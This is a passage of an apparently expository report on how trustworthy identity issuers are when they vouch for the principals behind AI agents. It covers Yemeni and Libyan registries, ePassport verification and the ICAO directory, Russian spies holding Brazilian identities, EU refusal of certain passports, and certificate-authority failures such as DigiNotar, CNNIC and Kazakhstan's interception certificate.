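The recognised government's registry in Aden is reliable for some people but hostile to others. Long-time residents can get a card with a biometric check, which makes the card harder for anyone else to use. In 2025, displaced people from the north who had never held a national identity card could not get the new one in Aden. They had to apply in their home areas, a rule the Global Protection Cluster attributed to local fears of demographic change. In Aden they were given temporary cards that did not count as formal identification.

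The same branch has been accused of giving identity cards to foreigners. Yemen Monitor's *Behind the Suspension of Smart Card Services in Aden* reports that the Interior Ministry referred the branch's manager for investigation and, after local authorities refused to accept this, cut off the system at the branch. The manager was loyal to a separatist movement that competed with the ministry for control of Aden, so a relying party abroad could not easily tell whether the ministry was stopping corruption or removing a rival.

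A credential that identifies its holder correctly can also put them in danger from the issuer's opponents. Fahmi Mohammad, a teacher from the Houthi-controlled part of Taiz, needed a passport for a medical trip to Egypt, so he obtained the biometric card that Yemen's government requires for one. The card identified him correctly, but in mid-2025 Houthi forces, who oppose that government, found it at a checkpoint. Mohammad told the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, that they held him for six months, accused him of spying and let him go for a ransom.

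The database behind the card also creates a risk of exposure. According to the Sana'a Center, it is in Saudi Arabia, and the government has not published its contract with the company that runs the system or any agreement on who may use the data. Some Yemenis now hold a card from each side, with two different national numbers, because phone companies reject the new one. Both cards may be accurate, but a scheme that allows one account per national number would count their holder as two people.

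### How one false credential multiplies

A false principal can attach one credential to as many agents as the rules and a computing budget allow, whereas a traveller can use a false passport at only one border at a time. Suppose that one credential in 1,000 is false and that its holder binds 1,000 agents to it, while each of the 999 honest holders binds two. About a third of all agents (1,000 of 2,998) then trace to a false principal, although 99.9% of the credentials are true.

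In general, let *p* be the share of credentials that are false, *m* the number of agents bound to each false credential and *h* the number bound to each honest one. The share of agents that trace to a false principal is

*F* = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

The next table varies the three numbers. Its last row uses the share of proven forgeries among Libya's family registrations, as if each registration were one credential.

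| False credentials | Agents per false credential | Agents per honest credential | Agents with a false principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 33.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 144 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 83.5% |
| 1 in 161 | 1,000 | 2 | 75.8% |

The result depends mostly on the ratio of *m* to *h*. If false and honest principals run equally many agents, the ratio is 1 and *F* equals *p*, just as with passports. When *p* is small, multiplying it by ten has almost the same effect as multiplying the ratio by ten. But the ratio can grow far more, because copying an agent is much easier than corrupting another clerk. Otsuka and colleagues warn that someone can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once under a single identity, each presenting the same credential.

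Nobody has measured the ratio for agents, and the figure of 1,000 is an assumption. Honest principals may also come to use many more than two agents each. One analysis that Otsuka and colleagues cite found 144 machine identities for every human one in large organisations, though that count includes ordinary software as well as AI agents. With 144 agents per honest credential, the false share would drop to 0.7%, unless dishonest principals used more agents too. The formula measures the number of agents rather than the harm they do, so it includes idle agents that do no harm.

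Libya offers some evidence that false identities are more common where they bring in money. Only 0.6% of family registrations were proven forgeries, but 86,090 of about 2 million state salaries, or 4.3%, went to people with forged national numbers, according to The Libya Observer. The two percentages count different things, so they can be compared only roughly. Still, a paymaster who relied on the register's overall rate of 0.6% would have expected much less fraud.

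A limit on agents per credential works only if false credentials are expensive or hard to get in bulk. If honest holders bind two agents each and one credential in 1,000 is false, a limit of 20 keeps the false share of agents just under 1%. But someone who wants 1,000 agents can try to get 50 false credentials, and if they manage it, the share returns to a third. The forged family record in Tripoli produced 19 national numbers, enough for 380 agents under that limit. Someone would also have to count each principal's agents across every service, and a large honest company would soon need an exemption.

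### Whether "unreliable" means anything

Every issuer makes mistakes. Well-run passport offices misspell names and occasionally employ a corrupt clerk, and an error rate of one in 1,000, which would satisfy many offices, could still leave a third of agents with false principals. Calling an issuer "unreliable" is still meaningful because issuers differ in ways that outsiders can measure, and a relying party can decide how much failure it will tolerate for a given purpose.

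The most obvious measures of error are the share of credentials that are false and the share of entitled people who cannot get one. An office can reduce the first by refusing more applicants, so neither rate means much alone. Both are hard to compare between countries. Libya's 34,000 suspected forgeries are nearly three times the number that Al-Sour had called proven, and an issuer that never investigates will report none. A fair comparison would need outside auditors to check a random sample of records in each country.

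Independence from the government of the day is harder to quantify, but one can find out who appoints and dismisses the head of the registry, and whether anyone outside its ministry can inspect the files. Yemeni law puts the registry under the Interior Ministry. Libya's registry also answers to an interior ministry, but the public prosecutor opened the forgery investigation and has had employees convicted, including one who received three years in prison for helping a foreigner obtain 13 national numbers, according to Libya Update. Such prosecutions offer some protection against corrupt clerks, but they don't show that prosecutors would act against a forgery the government ordered.

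Appeals can also be measured by how many people challenge a refusal, how many succeed and how long it takes. Tuareg applicants told Hadjer that their attempts ended in refusal or indefinite postponement, with officials citing security reviews or insufficient evidence. In Aden, a legal aid group negotiated access to the new card for displaced people whose old cards had expired or been lost or damaged. People who had never had a card remained excluded and had no old record to support their case.

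## Passports: authentic, true and recognised

A company that wants to know who is behind an agent will often ask for a passport. Whether it should accept the passport depends on three separate questions. A passport is *authentic* if the state named on its cover issued it and nobody has altered it since. It is *true* if its details about the holder are correct. It is *recognised* if the party checking it accepts that issuer's passports for the purpose at hand. A Libyan passport obtained through a forged family record is authentic but false. A Yemeni passport issued in Sana'a this year may be authentic and true, but the United States doesn't recognise it.

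### Checking the chip

An electronic passport has a chip that stores the details and photograph from the printed page. More than 140 states and other bodies issue these passports, and over a billion are in circulation, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards. The chip also holds a Document Security Object, a file with a digest of each piece of data and the issuer's signature over those digests.

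Each issuing state has one Country Signing Certificate Authority (CSCA), which is the trust anchor for all its passports. The CSCA issues document signer certificates for a series of other keys, and those keys sign the data on the passport chips. States commonly stop signing with a key after three months or 100,000 passports, whichever comes first. With that limit, a billion passports need at least 10,000 document signer certificates.

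At the border, the computer goes through these steps:

1. Read the data and the Document Security Object from the chip.
2. Compute the digests of the data and compare them with the digests in the object.
3. Check the signature on the object with the document signer certificate.
4. Check that certificate with the issuing state's CSCA certificate.
5. Make sure that neither certificate is on the state's current revocation list.

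According to ICAO's *ePassport Validation*, a successful check confirms that a genuine authority issued the passport and that nobody has altered the data since. The check doesn't always rule out a copy, because the signature stays valid when someone copies the signed data to another chip. Some chips guard against this with a private key that never leaves them. The border computer sends a random number, and the chip uses the key to prove that it is the original. An officer or a camera still has to compare the photograph with the traveller's face.

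States must publish a revocation list every 90 days, even if they have nothing to add. The list cancels certificates, not individual passports. If a state discovers that it has issued a passport to an invented person, revoking the document signer certificate could make up to 99,999 other passports fail verification, so the state has to report the single passport through police channels instead.

### The Public Key Directory

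Border computers need the right CSCA certificate for every country. If 140 issuers swapped certificates in pairs, they would need 9,730 exchanges and would have to repeat them as keys changed. ICAO therefore runs the Public Key Directory, to which participants upload their certificates and revocation lists.

When a state joins, it first delivers its CSCA certificate to ICAO by a secure route, such as a diplomatic bag. Email is also acceptable if ICAO checks the certificate against a digest that arrived separately. ICAO uses the certificate to validate everything the state uploads later, but doesn't publish it directly. CSCA certificates reach other countries in *master lists*, which are signed compilations of the certificates that participants have collected. ICAO also compiles a master list, which the United Nations signs.

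A border service that uses a master list has to trust whoever compiled it. ICAO notes that a service can be more confident in a certificate when it has copies from more sources. But ICAO warns that participants need not publish a master list, include any particular country or add new certificates promptly. A certificate may therefore be missing for reasons unrelated to the issuing country's honesty.

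In March 2026 the directory had 107 participants. ATCNews' *New ICAO border system will enhance security and process travellers faster* (2026) counted all of them as ICAO member states, but ICAO's own list includes six that are not: the United Nations, the European Union, the Southern African Development Community, Hong Kong, Macao and Bermuda. Biometric Update's *Nigeria achieves full ICAO PKD integration for its biometric passport* put the total at 111 by July. At least 30 issuers were still outside the directory, so other countries must obtain their certificates elsewhere. Russia, Iran and Belarus take part, while Somalia, Syria and Venezuela were not on the March list. A state must share its keys to join, but it doesn't have to show that its civil register is accurate.

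ICAO relaunched the directory on 27 March 2026, its first major update since 2015. The new system shows participants the state of their data in real time and can support health certificates, digital visas and new kinds of electronic identity card.

Nigeria's experience shows that an authentic passport can fail the check. The country had belonged to the directory since 2009 and sat on its board, yet some foreign border computers could not authenticate its passports. On 13 July 2026, Nigerian officials imported all of the country's existing CSCA certificates into the directory to fix this, according to the Nigeria Immigration Service's *Nigeria Strengthens Global Passport Authentication* (2026). Travellers should now face fewer delays and manual checks. The African Courier's *Nigeria finally fixes e-Passport verification problem* notes that the change gave Nigerians no new visa-free travel.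 It made their passports easier to authenticate but did not change other countries' opinion of the issuer.

A border officer can often deal with a chip that fails. ICAO's *System Requirements* suggests that when the computer detects no chip, the officer should check whether the passport should have one, look for signs of tampering and, if necessary, send the traveller for a second inspection. Biometric Update's *ePassport digital signatures still can't be verified by CBP* reported that in 2018, more than a decade after the directory opened, the US Department of Homeland Security still could not fully verify passport signatures. Its officers relied instead on the booklet, their databases and the traveller in front of them.

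### Genuine passports for invented Brazilians

Brazilian police have uncovered at least nine Russian intelligence officers who lived under Brazilian identities. According to a New York Times investigation by Schwirtz and Bradley, republished in the NZ Herald, Russia sent officers to Brazil to assume Brazilian identities before they moved on to spy elsewhere. One ran a 3D-printing business in Rio de Janeiro for years, and even his girlfriend didn't know who he was. The reporters explained in PBS News' *How Russia used Brazil as a spy factory for global espionage* that Brazilian passports were attractive because they allow visa-free travel to many countries.

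Sergey Cherkasov's case is the best documented. According to an FBI affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov*, his false identity began with a birth certificate issued in October 2009 for a Victor Muller Ferreira, supposedly born in Brazil twenty years earlier. The mother named on it was a real Brazilian who had died by then, but a close relative of hers knew of no child. The certificate was issued before Cherkasov first entered Brazil, in June 2010, on a Russian passport. That September he obtained Brazilian identity documents in Ferreira's name, and then a passport.

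The passport led to more documents. Under the name Ferreira, Cherkasov obtained American visas, opened bank accounts and got a Virginia driver's licence, according to the US Department of Justice. He also earned a graduate degree at Johns Hopkins University and won an internship at the International Criminal Court. Dutch officials turned him away in 2022, and the CIA told Brazil who he was.

Officials use the term *breeder document* for a document that people use to obtain others. If it contains an error, later issuers may repeat the error even if they work carefully. Suppose that one birth certificate in 1,000 is false, and that each person's identity card, passport and driver's licence depend on their birth certificate. The chance that all four documents are false is about one in 1,000, because a false entry in the birth certificate makes the other three wrong too. It would be one in a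 trillion if the documents were independent and each had the same error rate.

Investigators disagree more about how the births got into the register than about what the spies did. Brazil lets people register some rural births by declaring them before two witnesses, and local officials can be corrupt. But a forensic examination in April 2025 found no tampering in the old register books, according to NDTV's *Russian Spy Agency Might Have Planted Brazilian Birth Records 30 Years Ago* (2025). Investigators now suspect that Soviet operatives planted the entries decades ago. If they are right, stricter rules for new registrations would not remove the false entries already in the books.

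Cherkasov's passport would have passed every signature check, so police had to look for inconsistencies elsewhere. They searched millions of birth, passport, driving and social security records for "ghosts", people with a valid birth certificate but no trace of a life in Brazil until they appeared as adults and quickly collected documents. Police did much of this by hand because the databases did not connect easily. Foreign intelligence services then helped match some of the ghosts to known Russian officers.

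If others copy this method, they will also flag honest people. A refugee, or a farmer whose parents never registered the birth, may also have no records before adulthood and then apply for several documents at once. The Brazilian police treated the suspicious pattern as a reason to find the supposed mother's family. An automated check that treated it as proof would turn away many of the people whom civil registries have failed to document.

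### Stolen blanks and the INTERPOL database

Fraudsters can also start with a genuine booklet that no passport office has issued. When Islamic State captured government offices in Syria and Iraq, it gained access to blank passports. German authorities believed it held some 11,100 Syrian ones, according to The Times of Israel's *IS reportedly holding 11,100 blank Syrian passports*. A diplomat told The National that an earlier European watchlist included about 5,000 Syrian and 10,000 Iraqi blanks (*European countries circulate watchlist of missing Syrian and Iraqi passports*). The two Syrian counts probably include some of the same passports.

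The group may also have had portable passport-printing machines, according to a US Homeland Security report described in ABC7's *ISIS May Have Passport Printing Machine, Blank Passports*. The report left unclear where the machines were and whether the passport booklets were completely blank, but it mentioned a passport found in Turkey whose number showed it had been printed in territory the group held.

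Passports made from stolen blank booklets are not authentic, even though their paper and binding are. A chip check would normally catch them, because a thief cannot sign new data without the state's private key. If a passport has no chip, or the border service has no certificate for the country, the serial number may be the best remaining clue. DW reported that a foreign intelligence service gave German authorities a list of serial numbers from stolen passports, which were then entered into the database shared by the EU's passport-free Schengen area. Fabrice Leggeri, then head of the EU border agency Frontex, considered the value of such papers "very scant", because no one could guarantee that passports from a country at war were officially issued.

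INTERPOL, the international police organisation, runs a database of stolen and lost travel documents. An officer enters a passport's number and issuing country, and the system returns any report about it. Only the issuing country can add its passports, so the database is unreliable when that country has lost its records, doesn't know about the loss or theft, or wants to harm the holder.

| Passport presented | Does the database catch it? |
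|---|---|
| Stolen blank that the issuer has reported | Yes |
| Stolen blank that nobody has missed | No |
| Passport that its holder lent or sold without reporting it | No |
| Counterfeit with an invented number | No, unless the number matches a reported one |
| Genuine passport in an invented name | Only after the issuer finds out and reports it |
| Valid passport that a government has falsely reported as stolen | Yes, and the honest holder is stopped |

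A clean result therefore means only that the issuer has not reported this number. In Cherkasov's case, INTERPOL was more useful after the police had investigated. Brazil used INTERPOL notices about fraudulent documents to send the suspected spies' photographs and fingerprints to all 196 member countries, so a fingerprint match could still identify them if they used another passport in a new name.

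### Refusing an authentic passport

In 2022 the European Union decided not to accept certain Russian passports for visas or for crossing its external borders. The decision covers passports issued in, or to residents of, Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine and the breakaway Georgian territories of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Parliament approved it by 531 votes to 7, with 34 abstentions. Almost all member states had already announced that they would refuse such passports, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs vote not to accept passports issued by Russia in occupied areas*, so the decision mainly made their approach consistent.

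The EU disputed Russia's right to issue the passports. The legal text, reproduced in Europalov's *Ikke-anerkjennelse av russiske pass utstedt i okkuperte områder i Ukraina og Georgia* (2022), describes systematic passport-issuing in occupied regions as an infringement of international law and of Ukraine's territorial integrity. It doesn't allege that the names or photographs are false. Russia has been in ICAO's directory since 2012. If a passport from occupied Donetsk has a chip signed under Russia's usual CSCA certificate, it will pass the same check as one from Moscow.

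A border service could stop trusting Russia's CSCA certificate, as browser makers can with a website certificate authority, but it would then reject every Russian electronic passport, including those the EU still accepts. The decision instead required the European Commission to list the refused documents and the dates when Russia began issuing them. Officers applying the decision may need to know where a holder lived, which they can't learn from a signature.

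The European Parliament's *Non-recognition of Russian travel documents issued in occupied foreign regions* (2022) sets out the exceptions to non-recognition. Member states may accept a passport if the holder was a Russian citizen before the relevant date, descends from such a citizen, or was a minor or legally incapacitated when Russia issued it. The decision does not affect the right to asylum, and it lets states admit people case by case on humanitarian grounds. It also preserves the free movement rights of EU citizens' family members, who can sometimes enter without a valid travel document.

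Countries also refuse passports when they cannot reliably confirm the holder's details. After Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, many civil records were lost, and no authority controlled the whole country. The United States and Sweden are among the countries that have long refused Somali passports issued since then. A Somali passport may describe its holder correctly, but a consular officer has little reliable evidence to check it against. American consulates can put a visa on a separate form when they cannot put it in a passport, so a person whose passport is refused may still receive a visa.

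Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, sold citizenship to foreigners. EU officials considered its background checks on buyers too weak, and from 2022 the EU suspended visa-free travel for Vanuatu's citizens in stages, later removing the country from its visa-free list. The buyers were real people and actual citizens of Vanuatu. The country joined ICAO's directory in October 2022, so its passports were becoming easier to authenticate as they became much less useful for travel. The EU still accepts them as travel documents but requires a visa, which lets its own officials examine the holder.

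Shortages, long delays and high fees left many Venezuelans abroad with expired passports. From 2019 several countries, including the United States, Canada and Colombia, accepted some Venezuelan passports for a time after the printed expiry date. They judged that an expired passport was still good evidence of who someone was, even if the government that issued it would not or could not replace it.

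| Document | Main doubt or difficulty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Russian passport from an occupied region | Russia's right to issue it | EU refusal, with exceptions |
| Somali passport issued after 1991 | Accuracy of the records behind it | Refusal by several countries, sometimes with another way to apply |
| Vanuatu passport | Checks on people who bought citizenship | EU visa requirement |
| Expired Venezuelan passport | Holder's inability to renew it | Acceptance after expiry by several countries |

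### Passports without a home state

A host country can vouch for people whose own state will not. In 1922 Fridtjof Nansen, the League of Nations' refugee commissioner, persuaded governments to issue identity certificates to Russian refugees, many of whom had lost their citizenship after the revolution. The certificates, which became known as Nansen passports, let holders travel to countries willing to admit them. At first they didn't guarantee a right to return to the issuing country, so other governments were reluctant to let holders in.

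The 1951 Refugee Convention dealt with that problem. Countries that have joined it issue travel documents to refugees staying lawfully on their territory, recognise each other's documents and agree to readmit the holder while the document is valid. Other countries can still require a visa, but if they admit the refugee, they know which country has to take that person back.

A refugee travel document can still be wrong about the holder's name, because the host country may have no records from the country of origin. Germany sometimes adds a note that the personal details are based on the holder's own statements, so the relying party can see how the issuer obtained the name. An ordinary passport has no such note, even when the birth certificate used to obtain it also depends on what the applicant told a clerk.

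Belarus has stopped renewing passports at its embassies, and a Belarusian abroad who has not received asylum may not qualify for a refugee travel document. Host countries can issue other travel papers to foreigners in this position, but the rules vary by country.

### Whether refusing an issuer is justified

The argument for refusing an issuer's passports depends on three claims. The first is that the passports are poor evidence or that the issuer had no right to issue them. The second is that accepting them causes harm that refusing them would prevent. The third is that this harm outweighs what honest holders lose when their passports are refused.

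Somali records give a border officer reason to doubt a holder's identity, but the Russian passports from occupied Ukraine don't necessarily do so. Calling those passports "unreliable" would confuse a judgement about territory with one about evidence. A false passport also doesn't always show that its issuer is unfit. Refusing all Brazilian passports because of nine known spies, which nobody has proposed, would be a poor response to a fraud on that scale.

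The harm done by accepting a passport depends on what the relying party uses it for. An EU country that admits a traveller on a passport issued in occupied Donetsk might appear to accept Russia's authority there. A company that uses the same passport to learn a customer's name makes no comparable statement about borders. But wide acceptance by companies would make these passports more useful, and residents might find it harder to avoid taking one. A company that refuses them for that reason should admit that it is making a political choice. The EU's decision not to recognise these passports doesn't show that the names in them are wrong.

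Refusal may also fail to prevent the harm. The visa requirement for Vanuatu probably works fairly well, because visa-free travel was a large part of what buyers were paying for. Spies can more easily switch to another country's identity documents. Two Russian officers arrested in Slovenia were using Argentine identities, and some officers with Brazilian birth certificates moved on to Uruguay. A relying party that refuses only weak issuers gives fraudsters a reason to seek documents from stronger ones, where a false identity will attract less suspicion.

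The most serious objection to refusing a passport is that its holder suffers for a government's conduct without having chosen it. A relying party can answer that declining to rely on bad evidence isn't a punishment. This is reasonable in the Somali case if the holder can offer other evidence. It is less convincing when the passport identifies its holder correctly and the relying party refuses it because of who issued it.

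The EU concedes part of the objection by making exceptions for children, who didn't choose the passport, and for people who were already Russian citizens, who didn't gain citizenship through the occupation. But it makes no general exception for adults who took a Russian passport to get medical care, a pension or permission to work. They may still have a Ukrainian passport or qualify for humanitarian entry. For those with neither option, the refusal adds to the harm the occupation has already done.

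On balance, the EU's refusal is defensible at the border because it is limited and leaves people other ways to enter. It would be much harder to defend if every bank, phone company and website copied it without offering alternatives. The longstanding refusals of Somali passports also need regular review, since a judgement about the country's records in the 1990s may not apply to the office that issues its passports today.

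### Registering an agent from home

Suppose a registrar asks the director of Norvane, the company that ordered the pumps, to register its agent from home. The director photographs a passport, holds it against a phone so an app can read its chip, and points the camera at their face. No officer handles the passport or sees the director in person.

To decide whether the passport is authentic, the registrar needs the right certificates. The check is well established among commercial identity companies. For example, Veriff's *Cryptographical verification of ePassport data* describes how the company verifies the signature on the chip and traces the document signer certificate to a national authority. Getting permission to use ICAO's data for this is harder. Anyone can download much of the directory for free, but ICAO's *Private Sector Pilot* allows authorised companies to use it only in travel-related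 processes, which do not include registering an AI agent to buy pumps.

Fifty companies take part in the pilot, and enrolment closed in August 2026. According to the March announcement, a broader programme would follow in September, but ICAO now expects to launch a paid programme in 2027 and is still settling the arrangements. Until those are clear, designers of an agent registry can't assume that it will be able to use the directory.

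Some countries also publish their own CSCA certificates, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes a master list that companies may use commercially. Biometric Update's *What to do if certificates for passive authentication fail* cautions that the German office doesn't disclose how it obtained the certificates or how often it updates the list. A registrar relying on the list might not meet the requirements for some regulated uses, such as qualified electronic signatures. It would also have to decide how to handle countries missing from the list. If it treated "certificate not found" as "forgery", it would repeat what happened to Nigerian travellers, but without an officer to take a second look.

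Reading the chip is still much better than examining a photograph of the printed page, which someone can edit or generate with software. The registrar should require proof that the chip is an original wherever the passport supports it. Matching the director's face is less reliable, because the person being checked controls the phone and may be able to feed it a recorded or artificial video. Even a perfect match would show only that the passport's holder took part in the registration, not that they control the agent.

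It is harder for a remote registrar to establish whether the passport is true. The registrar has no access to the birth registers that Brazilian police searched and can't interview the mother's relatives. INTERPOL lets some approved companies, mainly in travel, submit passport numbers for screening, but an ordinary agent registrar cannot simply search its database. The registrar also tends to check the passport once, while the agent may operate for years. If Norvane's director turned out to be an invented person, the passport office could cancel the passport, but the agent's credential would keep working until someone told the registrar.

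Companies that check passports set their own policy on which ones to recognise. A border officer applying the EU's decision can consider a holder's age, earlier citizenship or need for protection. Registration software usually has a list of accepted countries and document types, and often nobody is available to consider exceptions. A government's border list, though convenient to copy, is meant for deciding who may enter a country. The seller in Lisbon needs to know who owes €40,000, and an expired Venezuelan passport or a refugee travel document might be enough to establish that. Neither those documents nor any other passport would give the seller an address at which to find the holder.

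A registrar could at least record more than the word "verified". It could note whether the chip's signature was valid, whether it had proof that the chip was original, what evidence it had that the details were true, and which rule it used to accept the issuer. For Norvane, the record might show a valid chip signature, a matching face and no evidence about the director beyond the passport. With that information, the seller might still have taken the order, but would have had good reason to ask for payment before shipping.

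## Certificate authorities: how a bad issuer is found and removed

Certificate authorities vouch for websites by issuing certificates. A few browser makers can make an authority's certificates almost useless within days, and have done so several times, whereas no organisation can make the whole world stop accepting a country's passports. Certificate authorities' failures are also unusually well documented, so they are good evidence of what it takes to find and remove a bad issuer.

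### Why the weakest authority matters

A browser's trust anchors are the authorities in its *root store*. Normally, any of them can vouch for any address. A bank may buy its certificate from a careful authority, but browsers would also accept a certificate for the bank's address from a careless authority that the bank has never dealt with. An attacker who has such a certificate and can redirect a customer's traffic can pose as the bank and read or change everything the customer and the bank send each other. This is called a *man-in-the-middle attack*, and the browser gives no warning of it.

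The danger grows with the number of authorities, because even a tiny one can vouch for Google's address. If a root store contains 100 authorities, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most authorities do very little business. According to Ryan Hurst's security blog, Unmitigated Risk (2025), seven organisations accounted for more than 99% of unexpired certificates in September 2025, while Microsoft's root store included well over a hundred organisations.

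Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, run the main root stores. Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) describes how Mozilla decides which authorities to trust. An authority must publish a statement of how it operates, undergo audits and follow the Baseline Requirements, a rulebook from the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body. Mozilla discusses serious failures on a public mailing list. It can remove an authority "at any time and for any reason", and says it will do so for "ongoing or egregious practices", meaning more than one significant mistake or a flagrant one that could seriously endanger users.

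### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for ordinary websites and Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012), a report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs a break-in there. An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and made the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates, but there may have been more, because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs stored on them.

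One false certificate covered Google's web addresses, and in August someone used it to intercept traffic in Iran. Browsers can check with an authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's records showed such checks on the Google certificate from 298,140 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough count of the victims, since several people can share one IP address. The interception may have exposed their email and Google passwords.

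DigiNotar had noticed part of the problem on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared certificates with the company's records. It revoked the false certificates it found and believed that it had contained the break-in. On 28 August, a Gmail user posted on a Google forum about a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome showed the warning because DigiNotar was not on its built-in list of authorities allowed to vouch for Google's own sites, a safeguard called *pinning*. A browser without such a list would have accepted the false certificate.

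Mozilla removed DigiNotar completely within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons. First, DigiNotar had known about false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own website. Second, nobody could tell how many existed. Third, people were already using them in attacks. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first kept trusting the certificates that DigiNotar issued for government services, because officials believed the intruder had not reached that part of the business. The officials withdrew that assessment after an audit, and Mozilla stopped trusting those certificates too.

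Even after DigiNotar was deleted from the list, its certificates could still pass if another authority had also signed its key, so the next update marked DigiNotar as explicitly distrusted, according to a Mozilla security advisory (2011). A Dutch court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, a little over three weeks after the Gmail user's post.

Mozilla had been gentler earlier that year with Comodo, a larger authority that also issued false certificates, because Comodo had contained the problem and reported it immediately. Such leniency gives authorities a reason to report their mistakes. But removing Comodo would have disrupted many more websites, and some readers of Mozilla's post suspected that Comodo's size had protected it. Another reader objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in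 Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

### CNNIC, 2015

*Maintaining digital certificate security* (Langley, 2015) reports that on 20 March 2015 Google learned of unauthorised certificates for several of its addresses. The certificates came from MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a nonprofit under China's internet regulator, had given MCS an *intermediate certificate*, which allows its holder to issue further certificates, and had set no technical limit on which addresses these could cover. CNNIC has since taken on a role in addresses for AI agents.

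The certificate was for a test and was valid for 23 days. MCS's contract allowed it to certify only its own addresses, but MCS put the private key in a firewall that inspects encrypted traffic. When someone on its network visited outside websites, the firewall automatically made certificates for those sites. Google and CNNIC did not believe that anyone had used these certificates outside MCS's test network.

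CNNIC had broken its own published rules, which did not provide for giving such certificates to outsiders. It had also repeatedly assured Mozilla that it was following Mozilla's policy. An audit might never have exposed the problem. Authorities had to check a sample of one certificate or 3% of those issued each quarter, and a random 3% sample misses any particular certificate 97% of the time.

On 1 April Google announced that its products would stop recognising CNNIC, with a temporary exception for existing certificates. Mozilla decided to reject only certificates dated 1 April or later, which gave CNNIC's customers time to find another issuer. Both invited CNNIC to reapply. CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible" (Grooten, 2015, *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store*). The security company Sophos (2015) checked and found that Apple and Microsoft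 still had CNNIC in their root stores in mid-April.

On an industry mailing list, Wang (2015), of the Chinese authority WoSign, complained that browser makers treated Western authorities more gently. Mozilla had compared the case with three earlier ones:

| Authority | What it did | Mozilla's response |
|---|---|---|
| Trustwave, United States, 2012 | Knowingly issued two intermediate certificates so that a company could intercept traffic on its own network | Blocked both certificates and warned all authorities |
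| TurkTrust, Turkey, 2013 | Issued intermediate certificates by mistake; someone used one for interception | Blocked them, delayed a pending application by about five months and had an extra audit done |
| ANSSI, France, 2013 | Issued one within the French government, where officials used it to intercept traffic | Blocked it and restricted ANSSI to French addresses, such as those ending in .fr |

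The Trustwave case is the hardest to reconcile with Mozilla's harsher treatment of CNNIC, because Trustwave sold certificates specifically for interception and CNNIC did not. But Mozilla explicitly warned all authorities after the Trustwave case, and CNNIC had three years to heed that warning. This is a reasonable ground for the harsher treatment, though it doesn't fully dispel the suspicion of a double standard.

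Mozilla's cut-off also relied on CNNIC to date its certificates honestly. To guard against backdating, Mozilla asked for a list of all existing certificates and planned to publish it. In 2016 Mozilla found that Wang's own company had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function, and stopped trusting the company's new certificates.

### Kazakhstan, 2015 to 2020

Kazakhstan's government created its own root certificate in 2015, calling it a national security certificate. No browser accepted it by default, so the government needed people to install it themselves. On 17 July 2019, internet providers texted their customers to tell them to do so. Once customers had installed the certificate, providers could intercept their encrypted traffic without setting off browser warnings. The interception ran until 26 July and again from 30 July to 7 August, according to an online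 summary of a study by Sundara Raman and colleagues (2020).

Sundara Raman and colleagues tested connections to 6,736 servers in Kazakhstan and found that the interception affected between 7% and 24% of them. They also tested the 10,000 most popular web domains and found 37 that triggered it, including 20 for Google services and seven for services connected with Facebook. All the affected connections passed through the network of Kazakhtelecom, the state telecommunications company.

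Chrome normally respects certificates that users install, because software developers and employers have legitimate reasons to inspect traffic on their own systems. Whalley (2019), of Google's Chrome security team, wrote that it was not appropriate to use this mechanism to intercept traffic on the public internet. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's Safari began blocking the Kazakh government's certificate on 21 August. By then the interception had stopped. President Tokayev had halted the rollout after a public outcry but left its legal basis in place, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* (2020).

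The government tried again on 6 December 2020. People in the capital without a new certificate could not reach Google, YouTube, Facebook, Netflix and several other services, according to cur.at's *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla ban Kazakhstan's MitM HTTPS certificate* (2020). All four companies agreed that month to block this certificate too (Mozilla, 2020).

A browser maker can stop a government from reading traffic with a false certificate, but it can't make the government let the traffic through. Browsers protected people's passwords and messages by rejecting the certificate, but someone in the capital could still have lost access to YouTube. Internet providers blocked the site for people without the certificate, and browsers rejected the connection for people with it.

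### Certificate Transparency

These discoveries involved a good deal of luck. Pinning protected only a few large sites, and a small bank would have had no similar warning. Certificate Transparency, which engineers developed after the DigiNotar break-in, puts certificates in public logs where anyone can look for false ones. Several independent organisations run the logs. The process works as follows:

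1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to several logs.
2. Each log returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, a promise to add the certificate to its public record within a set time, often 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches these promises to the final certificate.
4. The browser checks them, and most browsers reject a certificate that lacks promises from at least two logs.
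5. Services called *monitors* read the logs and alert the owners of web addresses to new certificates.

A dishonest log operator might try to delete an embarrassing entry. To prevent this, each log arranges its entries in a *hash tree*. For example, a log with four certificates, A, B, C and D, computes a digest of each, combines the digests of A and B into a new digest, and does the same for C and D. It then combines those two results into a single top digest, which it signs and publishes. Changing or deleting any certificate would change the top digest.

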